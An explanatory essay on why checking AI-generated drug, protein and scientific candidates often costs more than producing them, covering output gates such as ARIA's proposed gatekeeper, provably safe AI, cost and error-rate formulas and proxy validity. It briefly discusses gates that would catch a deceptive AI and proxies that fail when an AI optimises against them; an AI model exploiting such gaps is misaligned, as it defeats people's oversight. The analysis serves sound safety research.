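# When Testing an AI-Generated Candidate Costs More Than Producing It

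## Why checking is usually assumed to be cheap

AI systems now propose drug molecules, new materials, laboratory protocols and explanations for biological puzzles, often within seconds. Each proposal is a candidate that somebody has to test in the real world before anyone can rely on it. Some researchers who worry about the safety of powerful AI would check all its outputs before acting on them. That works best when checking takes much less work than producing the output. Mathematics is the standard example, since a computer can quickly confirm a proof that took years to find. In medicine, chemistry and much of experimental science, checking takes more work than producing a candidate. Finding out whether a proposed molecule treats a disease requires chemical synthesis, laboratory measurements and years of trials in people.

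José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, has seen how much work it takes both to produce and to test a single idea. His group studies cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), stretches of DNA that occur in more than 200 species of bacteria and can spread genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel much like phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, but how they enter cells was a puzzle. O'Hare explains in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* that a cf-PICI builds its own capsid, the shell that holds the DNA, but lacks the tail it needs to get into a cell. The group's experiments showed that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages. Since the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, a different tail lets a cf-PICI enter a different host.

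According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés's group took most of a decade to reach that answer. In 2024, before publishing it, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language-model agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Within two days he had five ranked explanations, and the first was the one his group had worked out. He suspected that someone had broken into his computer, so he emailed Google, which confirmed that the system had not seen his results.

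Comparing two days with a decade is uneven, though, because the two days produced a statement of a mechanism, while the decade also produced the reasons to believe it. (The decade is a loose figure, since O'Hare dates the group's discovery of cf-PICIs to 2023.) Co-Scientist also produced other ideas that seemed just as plausible on paper. An earlier version of the system's paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), reproduces one in which small membrane bubbles shed by bacteria help carry the DNA between species, along with an automated review listing published observations that the idea would explain. Without Penadés's laboratory results, a reader would have had little more than a ranking for choosing among these ideas.

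There are reasons to discount the system's achievement a little. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the group's research question, introduction and reference list. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing whom the magazine interviewed, was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into something new. She also called Google's study a "showcase paper" that outside scientists could not readily replicate. Her doubts concern how hard it was to propose the hypothesis and don't change how much work it took to establish the answer.

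The Imperial group tested Co-Scientist on a problem the group had already solved because it realised that a new answer might take years to validate, according to Levey in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, write that validation could take decades. Grading Co-Scientist was therefore quick only because the laboratory had already worked out the answer.

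### The output gate

An output gate is a rule or mechanism that blocks the use of an AI output until it passes a check. In 2024, the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research funder ARIA set out to build one version, called a "gatekeeper". This specialised AI would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits.

Checking is attractive because the user no longer has to trust the system that produced the candidate. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from a very capable system's internals whether it is honest or has the aims its makers intended. This matters much less if the check does not depend on the system's own claims.

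Formal proof is the clearest case. Every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a checker only has to confirm each step. Finding a proof is much harder, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their whole approach to AI safety on this difference in difficulty. They write that proofs are "cheap to check with inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". Their example is MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker runs in time proportional to the length of the proof and is only 300 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read. The checker applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a deceptive AI or a helpful one.

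From there Tegmark and Omohundro go on to a design for whole systems:

1. People, with AI help, write a specification of what a program must and must not do.
2. An AI writes the program together with a proof that the program meets the specification. Computer scientists call the package proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.
3. The hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any program that lacks a valid one.

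Guaranteed safe AI, a related family of proposals, has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate, and accuracy is much easier to achieve for a sorting algorithm than for a human liver.

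ARIA has since narrowed its aim. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate first on cybersecurity. The approach still depends on checking being easy. AI does the hard work of searching for a certificate, while the checker stays small and trusted. Software suits this approach because a program is already a formal object. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

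Drugs are a much worse fit, although Tegmark and Omohundro use them as an analogy. They note that a company must prove to experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug meets certain safety standards before selling it, and they want AI developers to face a similar demand, enforced automatically. But "prove" means something different in the two cases. The company gives the FDA evidence from laboratories, animals and patients, and gathering it is most of the expense. The FDA's experts can read the file far faster than the company could compile it, but that advantage does not extend to checking the underlying facts.

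### Wei's five conditions

In a July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei named the general pattern. Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to fill in but only moments to check. Other tasks take about as much effort to verify as to solve, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where a second person has to redo the sum to confirm it. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he breaks verifiability into five conditions.

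The table applies them to three checks. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. A binding assay is a laboratory test that measures how tightly a molecule attaches to its target, usually a protein. The drug trial is the kind of large patient trial that regulators expect before they approve a drug.

| Wei's condition | Proof in Lean | Binding assay | Drug trial |
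|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, given a formal statement of the theorem | Yes, for the claim that the molecule binds | Mostly, if the parties agree beforehand on what to measure |
| Fast: a check takes a few seconds | Usually seconds or minutes | No; hours or days, plus the time to make the molecule | No; often years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes, up to the supply of computers | Partly; robots help, but someone must make every molecule | Barely; each trial needs its own patients |
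| Low noise: the result tracks the quality of the solution | Almost perfectly | Well for binding, poorly for benefit to patients | Better than any cheaper test, with chance variation among patients |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | No; the checker accepts or rejects | Yes; binding strength is a number | Partly; effects are numbers, but trials differ in patients and comparisons |

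The Lean proof meets every condition except ranking, which hardly matters for a gate because a gate only passes or rejects each candidate. Wei wrote his conditions with training in mind, where a graded score helps a model improve, but he points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems also produces a graded score. For a gate, the fourth condition matters most, because a test that tracks the wrong thing will let bad candidates through, however fast it is.

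The assay column is hard to score because the score depends on which claim is being tested. Co-Scientist's work on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, is an example, although its assays measured cell growth, not binding. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirty top-ranked candidates went to cancer specialists, five drugs were then tested in the laboratory, and three of the five reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. In a later round, a compound called KIRA6 halved growth at a concentration of 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line, 1,750 nanomolar in another, and 180 nanomolar in a non-leukaemia control line, based on three independent experiments. These experiments are a sound test of the claim that the compound stops these cells growing.

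The cell test is a much weaker check on whether a drug helps patients. One of the three successful drugs, binimetinib, worked in most of the leukaemia lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. Yet an earlier mid-stage trial had found limited benefit from binimetinib alone in heavily pretreated patients whose leukaemia carried mutations in the RAS genes. Co-Scientist instead proposed using it in patients who had not yet been treated, and the cell results cannot show whether that would work. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they tested so few of the system's ideas because large-scale experimental validation was "infeasible".

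Checking is often assumed to be easy, probably in part because of selection. Wei observes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to catch on. People who spend their careers on such benchmarks therefore mostly see tasks that are easy to check. The most striking successes also come from tasks of this kind. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions as code, scores them and builds on the best, does very well on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, where a computer can score every attempt. In materials problems, a chemist still has to make a proposed catalyst and measure it, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that AlphaEvolve's top-scoring candidates are only leads.

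The work of checking can sometimes be done in advance. Wei gives the examples of a competition mathematics problem, which anyone can mark with the answer key, and coding exercises that come with a good set of test cases. Penadés's unpublished results were also an answer key, but they took years of work and could be used to grade answers to only one question. No answer key exists for a hypothesis that is new to everyone, and making one requires doing the experiment.

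Wei acknowledges this limit, writing that many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to come up with. His example is a diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

### Kinds of hard-to-check claim

The diet is hard to check, but more money and time would settle the question. Researchers know roughly how to do it. They would assign people to the diet or to a comparison, follow them for long enough, and count the illnesses and deaths.

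Money does not help in the same way when there is no agreed way to check a claim. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on disagreements about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI that gives its user a purported mathematical proof that a particular fridge is the best choice by the user's own long-term values. Even if the logic were flawless, the user could not verify the proof, because it must start from assumptions about those values, and the user does not understand those values well enough to tell whether the assumptions are right.

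Other questions have no general procedure that answers every case correctly. The classic example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. A gate can work around this by requiring each program to come with a proof that it stops and rejecting any program without one, though this means refusing some harmless software.

Candidate drugs, materials and scientific hypotheses are mostly like the diet. We know at least roughly how to test them, and the obstacles are money and time. Real decisions mix questions that an experiment can answer with questions that it can't. A trial can measure how often a drug damages the liver, but whether the benefit justifies that risk is a value judgement that a larger trial can't settle.

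Expense alone can undo much of the benefit of the gate, which was supposed to make trust in the author unnecessary. *LLM verification* (2025) predicts that language models will make an author's reputation matter less where human judgement is the ground truth, since checking there is cheap, and more where the ground truth lies in the world and checking is expensive. If that is right, a laboratory with ten thousand AI-generated candidates and the budget to test fifty will choose which to test by relying on the track record of the system that proposed them, so it will still depend on trust in the author.

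## How costs and delays change when the check is an experiment

A laboratory pays for every candidate twice, once to generate it and once to test it. Most candidates fail, so the price of a success has to cover the failures as well. The share of candidates that are good is the base rate, and the share of good candidates that the test passes is its sensitivity. Multiplying the two gives the chance that any one candidate becomes a confirmed success. If that chance is 1 in 100, the laboratory will go through 100 candidates on average for each success. The expected cost is therefore:

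cost per success = (generation cost + validation cost) / (base rate × sensitivity)

Suppose a model generates a candidate for $1, a test costs $10,000, 1% of candidates are good, and the test never misses a good one. Each success then costs $10,001 / 0.01, or $1,000,100. Only $100 of that pays for generation. Halving the generation cost saves $50 per success, while doubling the share of good candidates to 2% saves about $500,000.

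A laboratory can therefore justify spending far more on generation. If a slower model doubled the base rate, the laboratory would break even at $10,002 to generate each candidate, about ten thousand times what it paid before.

Real prices for designed proteins show a similar gap at a smaller scale. Naughton, in *How to Design Antibodies*, puts the computing cost of 100 trial designs at about $10, or ten cents each. A contract laboratory charges $119 to $215 to make one design and measure how tightly it binds its target, more than a thousand times as much. The gap narrows when a designer generates many candidates for each one tested. Naughton's full campaign of 50,000 designs costs roughly $3,000 to $6,000. If the designer sends the best 100 to the laboratory, computing costs $30 to $60 per tested design, which is the generation cost to use in the formula.

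### When the test makes mistakes

Real tests miss some good candidates and pass some bad ones. Lowering the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% raises the cost per success in the example to about $1.11 million. False positives make it hard to tell which passing candidates are successes.

Take 1,000 candidates with a 1% base rate, and a test with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. Ten candidates are good and nine of them pass. Of the 990 bad ones, about 50 pass. The laboratory ends up with about 59 passes, of which nine are good, or 15%. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

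share of passes that are good = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

A manager who counted every pass as a success would estimate the cost per success at about $171,000, but a good candidate actually costs $1.11 million.

The table keeps the same test and the same $10,001 per candidate and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Share of passes that are good | Cost per good candidate that passes |
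|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | $11.1 million |
| 1% | 15% | $1.1 million |
| 10% | 67% | $111,000 |
| 27% | 87% | $41,000 |

When an output gate relies on an error-prone assay, a pass doesn't remove the need to trust the system that proposed the candidate. How much confidence a pass justifies depends on the base rate of good candidates, and so on how good that system is.

Retesting the candidates that pass can make the results much more reliable. In the 1% example, a second test with the same error rates would raise the share of good candidates among those that pass both from 15% to 77%, and would add only about 6% to the cost of testing. But this assumes that the two tests make errors independently, and a flaw in the method can cause the same error when an assay is repeated.

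For *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) sent protein designs to two laboratories that measured binding in different ways. Their results agreed for 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. One design against a Nipah virus protein seemed to bind at one laboratory, but it gave the same signal with an unrelated protein, and the other laboratory detected no binding. Repeating the measurement on the first laboratory's instrument might well have produced the same false signal.

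### What a real base rate looks like

Protein design now provides real base rates for these formulas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes language models that design proteins using reasoning and code. A partner laboratory, Onava, made and tested 322 small proteins that the models had designed to bind one of five targets. Thirty-five bound, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report. That is about 11%, or roughly nine tests per binder, which would cost about $1,100 to $1,900 at the prices Naughton gives.

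Specialised structure-prediction tools had already helped choose which designs to make, so the pass rate for unfiltered designs may be lower than 11%. The pass rate equals the base rate only if the assay makes no errors. With the error rates in the example above, an 11% pass rate would mean that about 7% of the designs really bind.

The average also combines targets with very different results. Eighteen of the 35 binders were for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one was for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. If OpenAI divided the designs evenly among the targets, it tested fewer than four designs per binder for IL-17A and about 64 for TrkA.

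Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, reports a higher binding rate for the company's Claude models, which ran specialised open-source design software. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. The rate varied widely by target, from 72 of 90 designs for one to none of 90 for another. A laboratory starting on a new target therefore doesn't know what share of its designs will bind until it has paid to test some.

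In these campaigns, a larger computing budget per design also went with a higher hit rate. When Claude worked on 14 targets at once, it had $50,000 in total, or about $119 for each design it delivered. When it worked on one target at a time, it had $10,000 per target, or about $333 per design. One of the models, Mythos Preview, attempted 13 targets both ways. Its hit rate on them was 27% when it worked on the targets together and 37% when it worked on them one at a time.

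With those figures in the cost formula, the larger budget pays for itself only if a test costs more than about $450. At $200 a test, accepting the lower hit rate and testing more designs is cheaper. At $10,000 a test, the larger budget cuts the cost per binder by about a quarter. The comparison is rough, since each campaign ran once and Shanehsazzadeh can't separate the effect of money from the effect of concentrating on one target. It also leaves out the cost of running Claude. Even so, generation was no longer cheaper than testing, because computing for these designs cost about as much as a binding test, or more.

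All these rates measure only binding, which is an early step towards a useful protein. A protein that binds its target may also bind other molecules, fall apart in storage, have no effect on the disease or harm the patient. OpenAI's designs still need tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety, according to oaoage. Nobody tested the Claude designs for activity either.

A stricter definition of success lowers the base rate, even in the same data. Binding strength is usually given as the concentration at which half the target is occupied, so a lower number means tighter binding. Designers often count anything below one micromolar as a success, although Naughton thinks binding at that level would probably be too weak for a medicine. Of the 354 Claude binders, 42 met a threshold a thousand times stricter, one nanomolar. If a project needs binding that tight, its base rate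 is about 3%, and each success takes more than eight times as many tests as it would if every binder counted.

### Backlog, throughput and latency

Tests take time as well as money. Suppose a model delivers 1,000 candidates a day to a laboratory that can test 20. The backlog grows by 980 a day, and after a year it contains about 358,000 candidates, which would take the laboratory 49 years to test. Sorting the queue changes which candidates get tested, but the laboratory can still test only 20 a day.

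Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, makes a similar calculation for scientific papers. Filtering works only while the resources needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stay within what the community has. Ma argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened it. The same goes for candidates, since a chemist who spends a week designing each molecule will not produce more than a laboratory can test.

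When the check is an experiment, the slowest stage limits how many candidates can be tested. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents generate 10,000 compositions, simulations cut them to 40, and the programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room to measure only two. Generating 20,000 compositions might improve the final two, but the laboratory would still measure only two.

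Throughput is the number of tests a laboratory can finish in a given period, and spending more money can often increase it. GenScript's *Meet the AIDD Agent*, a contract laboratory's sales page, lists protein assays that can scale to 4,000 a day. Twist Bioscience has announced, but not yet launched, a service that makes antibodies without living cells, with prices starting at $87.75 each. At that price, making 1,000 antibodies a day would cost about $32 million a year, excluding the cost of measuring them. A large drug company could afford that, and the backlog would disappear, at least for binding tests.

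Some kinds of experimental capacity are harder to increase by spending more money. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point to the limited supply of volunteers for clinical trials. They add that more personalised treatments could worsen the shortage by dividing patients into smaller groups. In physics, many experiments depend on a few enormous facilities that take years to build.

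Latency is the time one test takes from start to result, and running more tests in parallel doesn't shorten it. A company with enough money can test a thousand drought-resistant crops at once, but it still has to wait for them to grow. Tomašev and colleagues write that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time." Treatments for chronic diseases need years of follow-up for the same reason.

Part of the delay comes from queueing, shipping and handling, which money can reduce. The laboratory Naughton describes returns binding results in a few weeks, while GenScript advertises as few as four days from sequence to data. The rest of the delay is the time it takes for what is being measured to happen, such as a plant growing or a slow disease progressing, and a faster robot won't shorten it.

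Latency matters most when each result guides the next experiment. If a round of testing takes three weeks, a project can fit in about 17 rounds a year. If a round takes four days, it can fit in about 90. A project that tests crops may fit in one or two. Buying more throughput helps by allowing more tests per round, but researchers still have to wait for the results of one round before using them to plan the next.

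### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument about processors that applies to research as well. Speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part used to take. In its usual form, Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here *p* is the improved part's original share of the total time, and *k* is how many times faster that part has become. If ideas take 5% of a project's time and become instant, *p*/*k* falls to zero and the project runs 1/0.95 times as fast, or about 5% faster. A ten-year project would finish six months early. Doubling the speed of the other 95% would make the project almost twice as fast.

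Faster design therefore helps less when tests are slow. Claude's campaigns against many targets took 48 hours. If laboratory testing then takes three weeks, design is about 9% of the cycle, and making it instant would speed up the cycle by about 10%. If testing takes four days, design is a third of the cycle, and the speedup would be 50%.

One objection is that AI will speed up much more than generating ideas, since researchers also spend time planning experiments, writing software and analysing results. The share of a project that AI can shorten may therefore be well above 5%. DeBardeleben accepts this but replies that some of the work depends on measurements nobody has made, which a model can't supply by reasoning.

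Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but good ideas can reduce it. A group that starts with the right hypothesis can skip the experiments it would have run on the wrong ones. This corresponds to a higher base rate in the cost formula. An AI system that had the same ideas as its users, only sooner, would save them the 5%, while one with better ideas could save them much more by reducing the number of experiments they run.

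### The gate's dilemma

An output gate in front of the laboratory with the backlog needs a rule for the 980 candidates that go untested each day. At a 1% base rate, about ten of the 1,000 candidates produced each day are good. If the gate blocks every untested candidate and the laboratory picks its 20 at random, the gate holds back 98% of the good ones. With the error rates used earlier, it releases about one candidate a day, but a good one only every five or six days.

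If the gate instead lets untested candidates through, about 970 bad ones pass each day along with nearly all the good ones, which makes it almost useless as a safety check. The consequences depend on how the candidates are used. A researcher who orders another assay on a useless molecule wastes some money, but a doctor who gives a patient a toxic one harms the patient.

A cheap first screen can reduce the number of candidates waiting for the full test, but if a candidate skips that test, the only evidence of its safety is what the screen can show. More laboratories would reduce the backlog but wouldn't make each test faster. Even with unlimited capacity, each candidate has to wait for its test to finish, and if that takes five years, people who might have benefited from a good candidate wait five years too.

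This choice rarely arises when checking formal proofs, though mathematics does have some backlogs. DeBardeleben describes a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. Many come with proofs in Lean. For the rest, the slow part is now formalizing the arguments or finding people to review them. More computing can often clear that kind of backlog, but it can't shorten a biologist's wait for an animal to age.

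### Can experiments become cheap?

Genome sequencing is the best reason to think that an expensive test can become cheap. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a full human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold fall would cut the $10,000 test in the first example to $10. A success would then cost $1,100, and the $1 spent generating each candidate would make up 9% of the total, up from about 0.01%.

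Designed proteins have also become cheaper to find because fewer designs need testing. Early projects screened between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders, according to Shanehsazzadeh, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds. Much of that saving came from a higher base rate of binders among the designs, which would have cut costs even if the price of each test had stayed the same.

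By contrast, the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, after adjusting for inflation. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of physical testing to remain hard to reduce without major investment in scientific infrastructure. Other tests could therefore still become cheaper, as sequencing did, especially those that laboratories can standardise and run in parallel.

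Sequencing had one large advantage, though. The DNA is already in the sample, so a better machine can read it faster. A trial that measures whether patients are alive five years after treatment has to follow them for five years, whatever equipment it uses.

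## Cheap substitutes for the experiment and how well they predict it

A laboratory that can't run the full experiment on every candidate usually starts with a proxy, a cheaper test meant to predict the full experiment's result. For drugs, the main proxies, from cheapest to most expensive, are learned predictors, physics simulations, cell assays and animal models.

### What each proxy measures and omits

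A learned predictor is a statistical model trained on past measurements. It uses a molecule's structure to estimate a property, such as whether the molecule will block a certain protein, at almost no cost. Its estimates can be good for molecules that resemble the ones it was trained on, but they are less reliable for unfamiliar molecules, which are often the ones a laboratory most wants an AI system to propose.

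A physics simulation calculates what should happen from equations. Chemists use simulations to study, for example, how a molecule attaches to a protein or whether a new battery electrolyte will be stable. Simulations differ from reality because programmers leave out some of the physics and because dividing space and time into steps adds errors. Researchers call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

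A close match with real data doesn't rule out such errors. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) describes a heated plate with a glued joint inside it, and a simulator that has no joint. After fitting, the simulator reproduces the plate's temperatures almost perfectly, but its value for the material's thermal conductivity is 12% too low.

A cell assay tests the actual molecule on living cells, so it can show whether the molecule enters a cell and what it does there. It omits the rest of the body, including the liver, which may break the drug down. The cells may also match the disease poorly. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues give the example of cancer researchers who for decades screened drugs on fast-growing cells. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more.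 The screens found drugs that cure childhood leukaemias but do little for most patients with advanced cancer.

An animal model tests the drug in a whole body, but in another species and often with treatment that a hospital couldn't provide. According to a 2007 review that Scannell and colleagues quote, at least 883 stroke drugs had shown some benefit in animals, but of the 97 that researchers had tried in people, only two clearly worked. In studies of tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, animals typically received it ten minutes after the stroke, while patients received it after five hours. Animal results can predict human results well when the conditions match. The clot-dissolving drug alteplase, one of the two successes, works in mice when given within about three hours of a stroke and in people when given within about four and a half.

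Substitute tests can also reject good candidates. In 1932 Gerhard Domagk found a dye that protected mice from streptococcal infection but did nothing to the bacteria in a culture dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form. That work led to Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. If Domagk had tested dyes in mice only after they had worked in a dish, he would have rejected this one.

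### Why existing records cannot replace an experiment

Existing data, such as health records, are another cheap substitute. Suppose the records show that people who take a certain vitamin have fewer heart attacks. The vitamin may protect the heart, or the people who take it may smoke less. Both explanations fit the records, but they predict different results if doctors give the vitamin to everyone. A randomised trial can tell them apart because it assigns the vitamin at random, regardless of patients' habits.

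Tomašev and colleagues make this point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which puts observing that two things go together on a lower rung than changing one to see what happens to the other. More records of the same kind would carry the same bias. Researchers can sometimes draw causal conclusions from records by adding assumptions, for instance that they have measured everything that affects both vitamin use and heart disease, but they can't confirm that from the records alone. A newly designed molecule has no patient records.

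Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues that AI models trained on static data learn only correlations, however large the models grow. This seems too strong for models trained on scientific papers, which report many interventions, though only ones that somebody has already tried.

A simulation lets researchers intervene, but only on the simulated system. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations as filters to reduce the number of real experiments, not to replace them.

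### What a filter saves

Even a rough filter can save a lot of money. Suppose 1% of 1,000 candidates are good, each candidate costs $2 to generate and screen, and the final test costs $10,000 per candidate and makes no mistakes. A screen with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate passes eight of the ten good candidates and 99 of the 990 bad ones.

The laboratory then runs 107 final tests. Its total bill is $1,072,000, or about $134,000 for each of the eight successes. The general formula is:

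cost per success = (cost to generate and screen + share that pass the screen × cost of final test) / (base rate × screen's sensitivity)

The table compares this screen with better and worse ones. The first row leaves out the screen and charges $1 for generation.

| Screen | Final tests per 1,000 candidates | Good candidates found | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | $1,000,100 |
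| 80% sensitivity, 50% false positives | 503 | 8 | $629,000 |
| 80% sensitivity, 10% false positives | 107 | 8 | $134,000 |
| 80% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 18 | 8 | $22,600 |

Generating and screening account for only $250 of each cost per success, so making the screen more accurate saves far more than making it cheaper, which saves almost nothing. A laboratory using the 10% screen could pay up to about $890 more per candidate for the 1% screen and still break even.

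All three screens reject a fifth of the good candidates, and the cost per success doesn't account for the effect on patients who needed one of those drugs. The laboratory also has no cheap way to discover that it rejected a good candidate. With the 10% screen, the 893 rejects include two good candidates. Testing rejects at random would find one good candidate per 447 tests, which would cost about $4.5 million.

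This two-stage process releases no bad candidates when used as an output gate, but only because the final test is perfect. If the gate used the 10% screen alone, 99 of the 107 candidates it released would be bad.

### Scannell and Bosley's model

A screen's sensitivity and false positive rate both change when the laboratory moves the pass mark. Predictive validity doesn't depend on a pass mark, because it is the correlation, across candidates, between the proxy's score and the outcome that matters. A value of 1 means the score predicts the outcome perfectly, and 0 means it gives no information about the outcome.

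Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model to work out how much predictive validity is worth. Every candidate has a proxy score, *Y*, and a true outcome, *R*, such as how well a drug would do in patients. Across all candidates, both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the proxy's predictive validity. A candidate is good if *R* is above a threshold *r*. The laboratory selects it if *Y* is above a threshold *y*. The share of selected candidates that are good is then:

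share good = P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*)

The threshold *y* also represents screening throughput. A laboratory that selects only the top thousandth of candidates has to screen about 1,000 for each one it selects, so a laboratory that can screen more can use a stricter threshold.

The table applies the formula to a search in which one candidate in 1,000 is good.

| Candidates screened per selection | Validity 0.2 | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.8 |
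|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% good | 1.4% | 2.3% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 5% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 11% | 24% | 92% |

In the middle row, raising validity from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of good selections. Scannell and colleagues calculate that a laboratory with the weaker proxy would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement. Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, raising validity by 0.1 improved selection more than a tenfold increase in throughput did. At the upper end, it could match a hundredfold increase. With a validity of 0.2, more than 98% of selections are still bad even when a laboratory screens a million candidates for each one.

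These results depend on good candidates being rare, at most about one in ten, so they apply more to early screening than to late trials. They depend less on the bell curves, since Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with other distributions. The results also assume that the proxy works as well for the highest-scoring candidates as for ordinary ones. That assumption is more doubtful, and it can fail when an AI system is free to design whatever scores highest.

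The history of antibiotics seems to fit the model. Domagk found his drug by testing perhaps a few hundred dyes in infected mice. From the mid-1990s, drug companies screened far larger collections against isolated bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, with up to 500,000 compounds each, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into trials. Tests on isolated proteins could not show whether a compound would get through a bacterium's cell wall and avoid being pumped back out, as it would have to in Domagk's mice, which carried whole bacteria.

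Scannell and colleagues calculate that the compound that scores best out of 200 on a proxy with validity 0.8 is more likely to work than the one that scores best out of ten million on a proxy with validity 0.2. By the formula above, their chances of working are roughly 11% and 2%. But Scannell and colleagues chose those validities as illustrations, and nobody measured them. GlaxoSmithKline was also looking for drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder than what Domagk did.

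Researchers usually can't measure precisely how well a proxy predicts a drug's performance in patients, because the candidates the proxy rejects are never tested in patients. Even distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take hundreds of candidates with known outcomes.

Scannell and Bosley also use the model to explain why the cost of developing a drug kept rising while research tools improved. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. They hypothesize that the best proxies led to good drugs, and researchers then moved on to diseases with worse proxies. Stricter regulation and competition from older drugs also raised costs, so rising costs alone don't show whether the hypothesis is right. Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010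 and that output has been roughly flat since.

### What a pass rate hides

Companies often judge a research programme by how many of its candidates pass each test. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, object that this mixes correct passes with mistaken ones. They split the pass rate into two parts:

chance of passing = P(good) × true positive rate + P(bad) × false positive rate

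*The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development* has an example with 25 good treatments and 75 bad ones. A test with 50% sensitivity (the true positive rate) and a 5% false positive rate passes 12.5 good treatments and 3.75 bad ones on average, for a pass rate of about 16%. A worse test, with 35% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, would pass 8.75 good ones and 7.5 bad ones. The pass rate is the same, but the share of passes that are good falls from 77% to 54%.

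The three levels of Mellnik and Scannell's full model are the result a laboratory observes, the result it would get without measurement noise, and the drug's eventual success. A larger study reduces the noise, but if the study measures the wrong thing, its result still won't predict the drug's success.

In one of their examples, 39% of candidates pass the test, whatever its validity. Raising the validity from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a passing candidate 18% more likely, in relative terms, to be worth having. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 1.5%. The second gain is small because the test is lenient. Only about 2% of all candidates are worth having, so if 39% pass, even a perfect test can't raise the share of worthwhile candidates among those that pass above about 6%. A laboratory therefore needs a strict threshold to get the full benefit of an excellent proxy.

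They also link four stages of drug development, from laboratory work to approval. About 5% of candidates are worth having at the start, compared with 38% of those that pass every stage. If none of the tests had any predictive validity, just as many candidates would pass, but only 5% of them would be worth having. When a developer reports that most of an AI system's molecules pass a screen, readers therefore learn little about the molecules' quality unless they also know the screen's error rates.

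### The optimiser's curse

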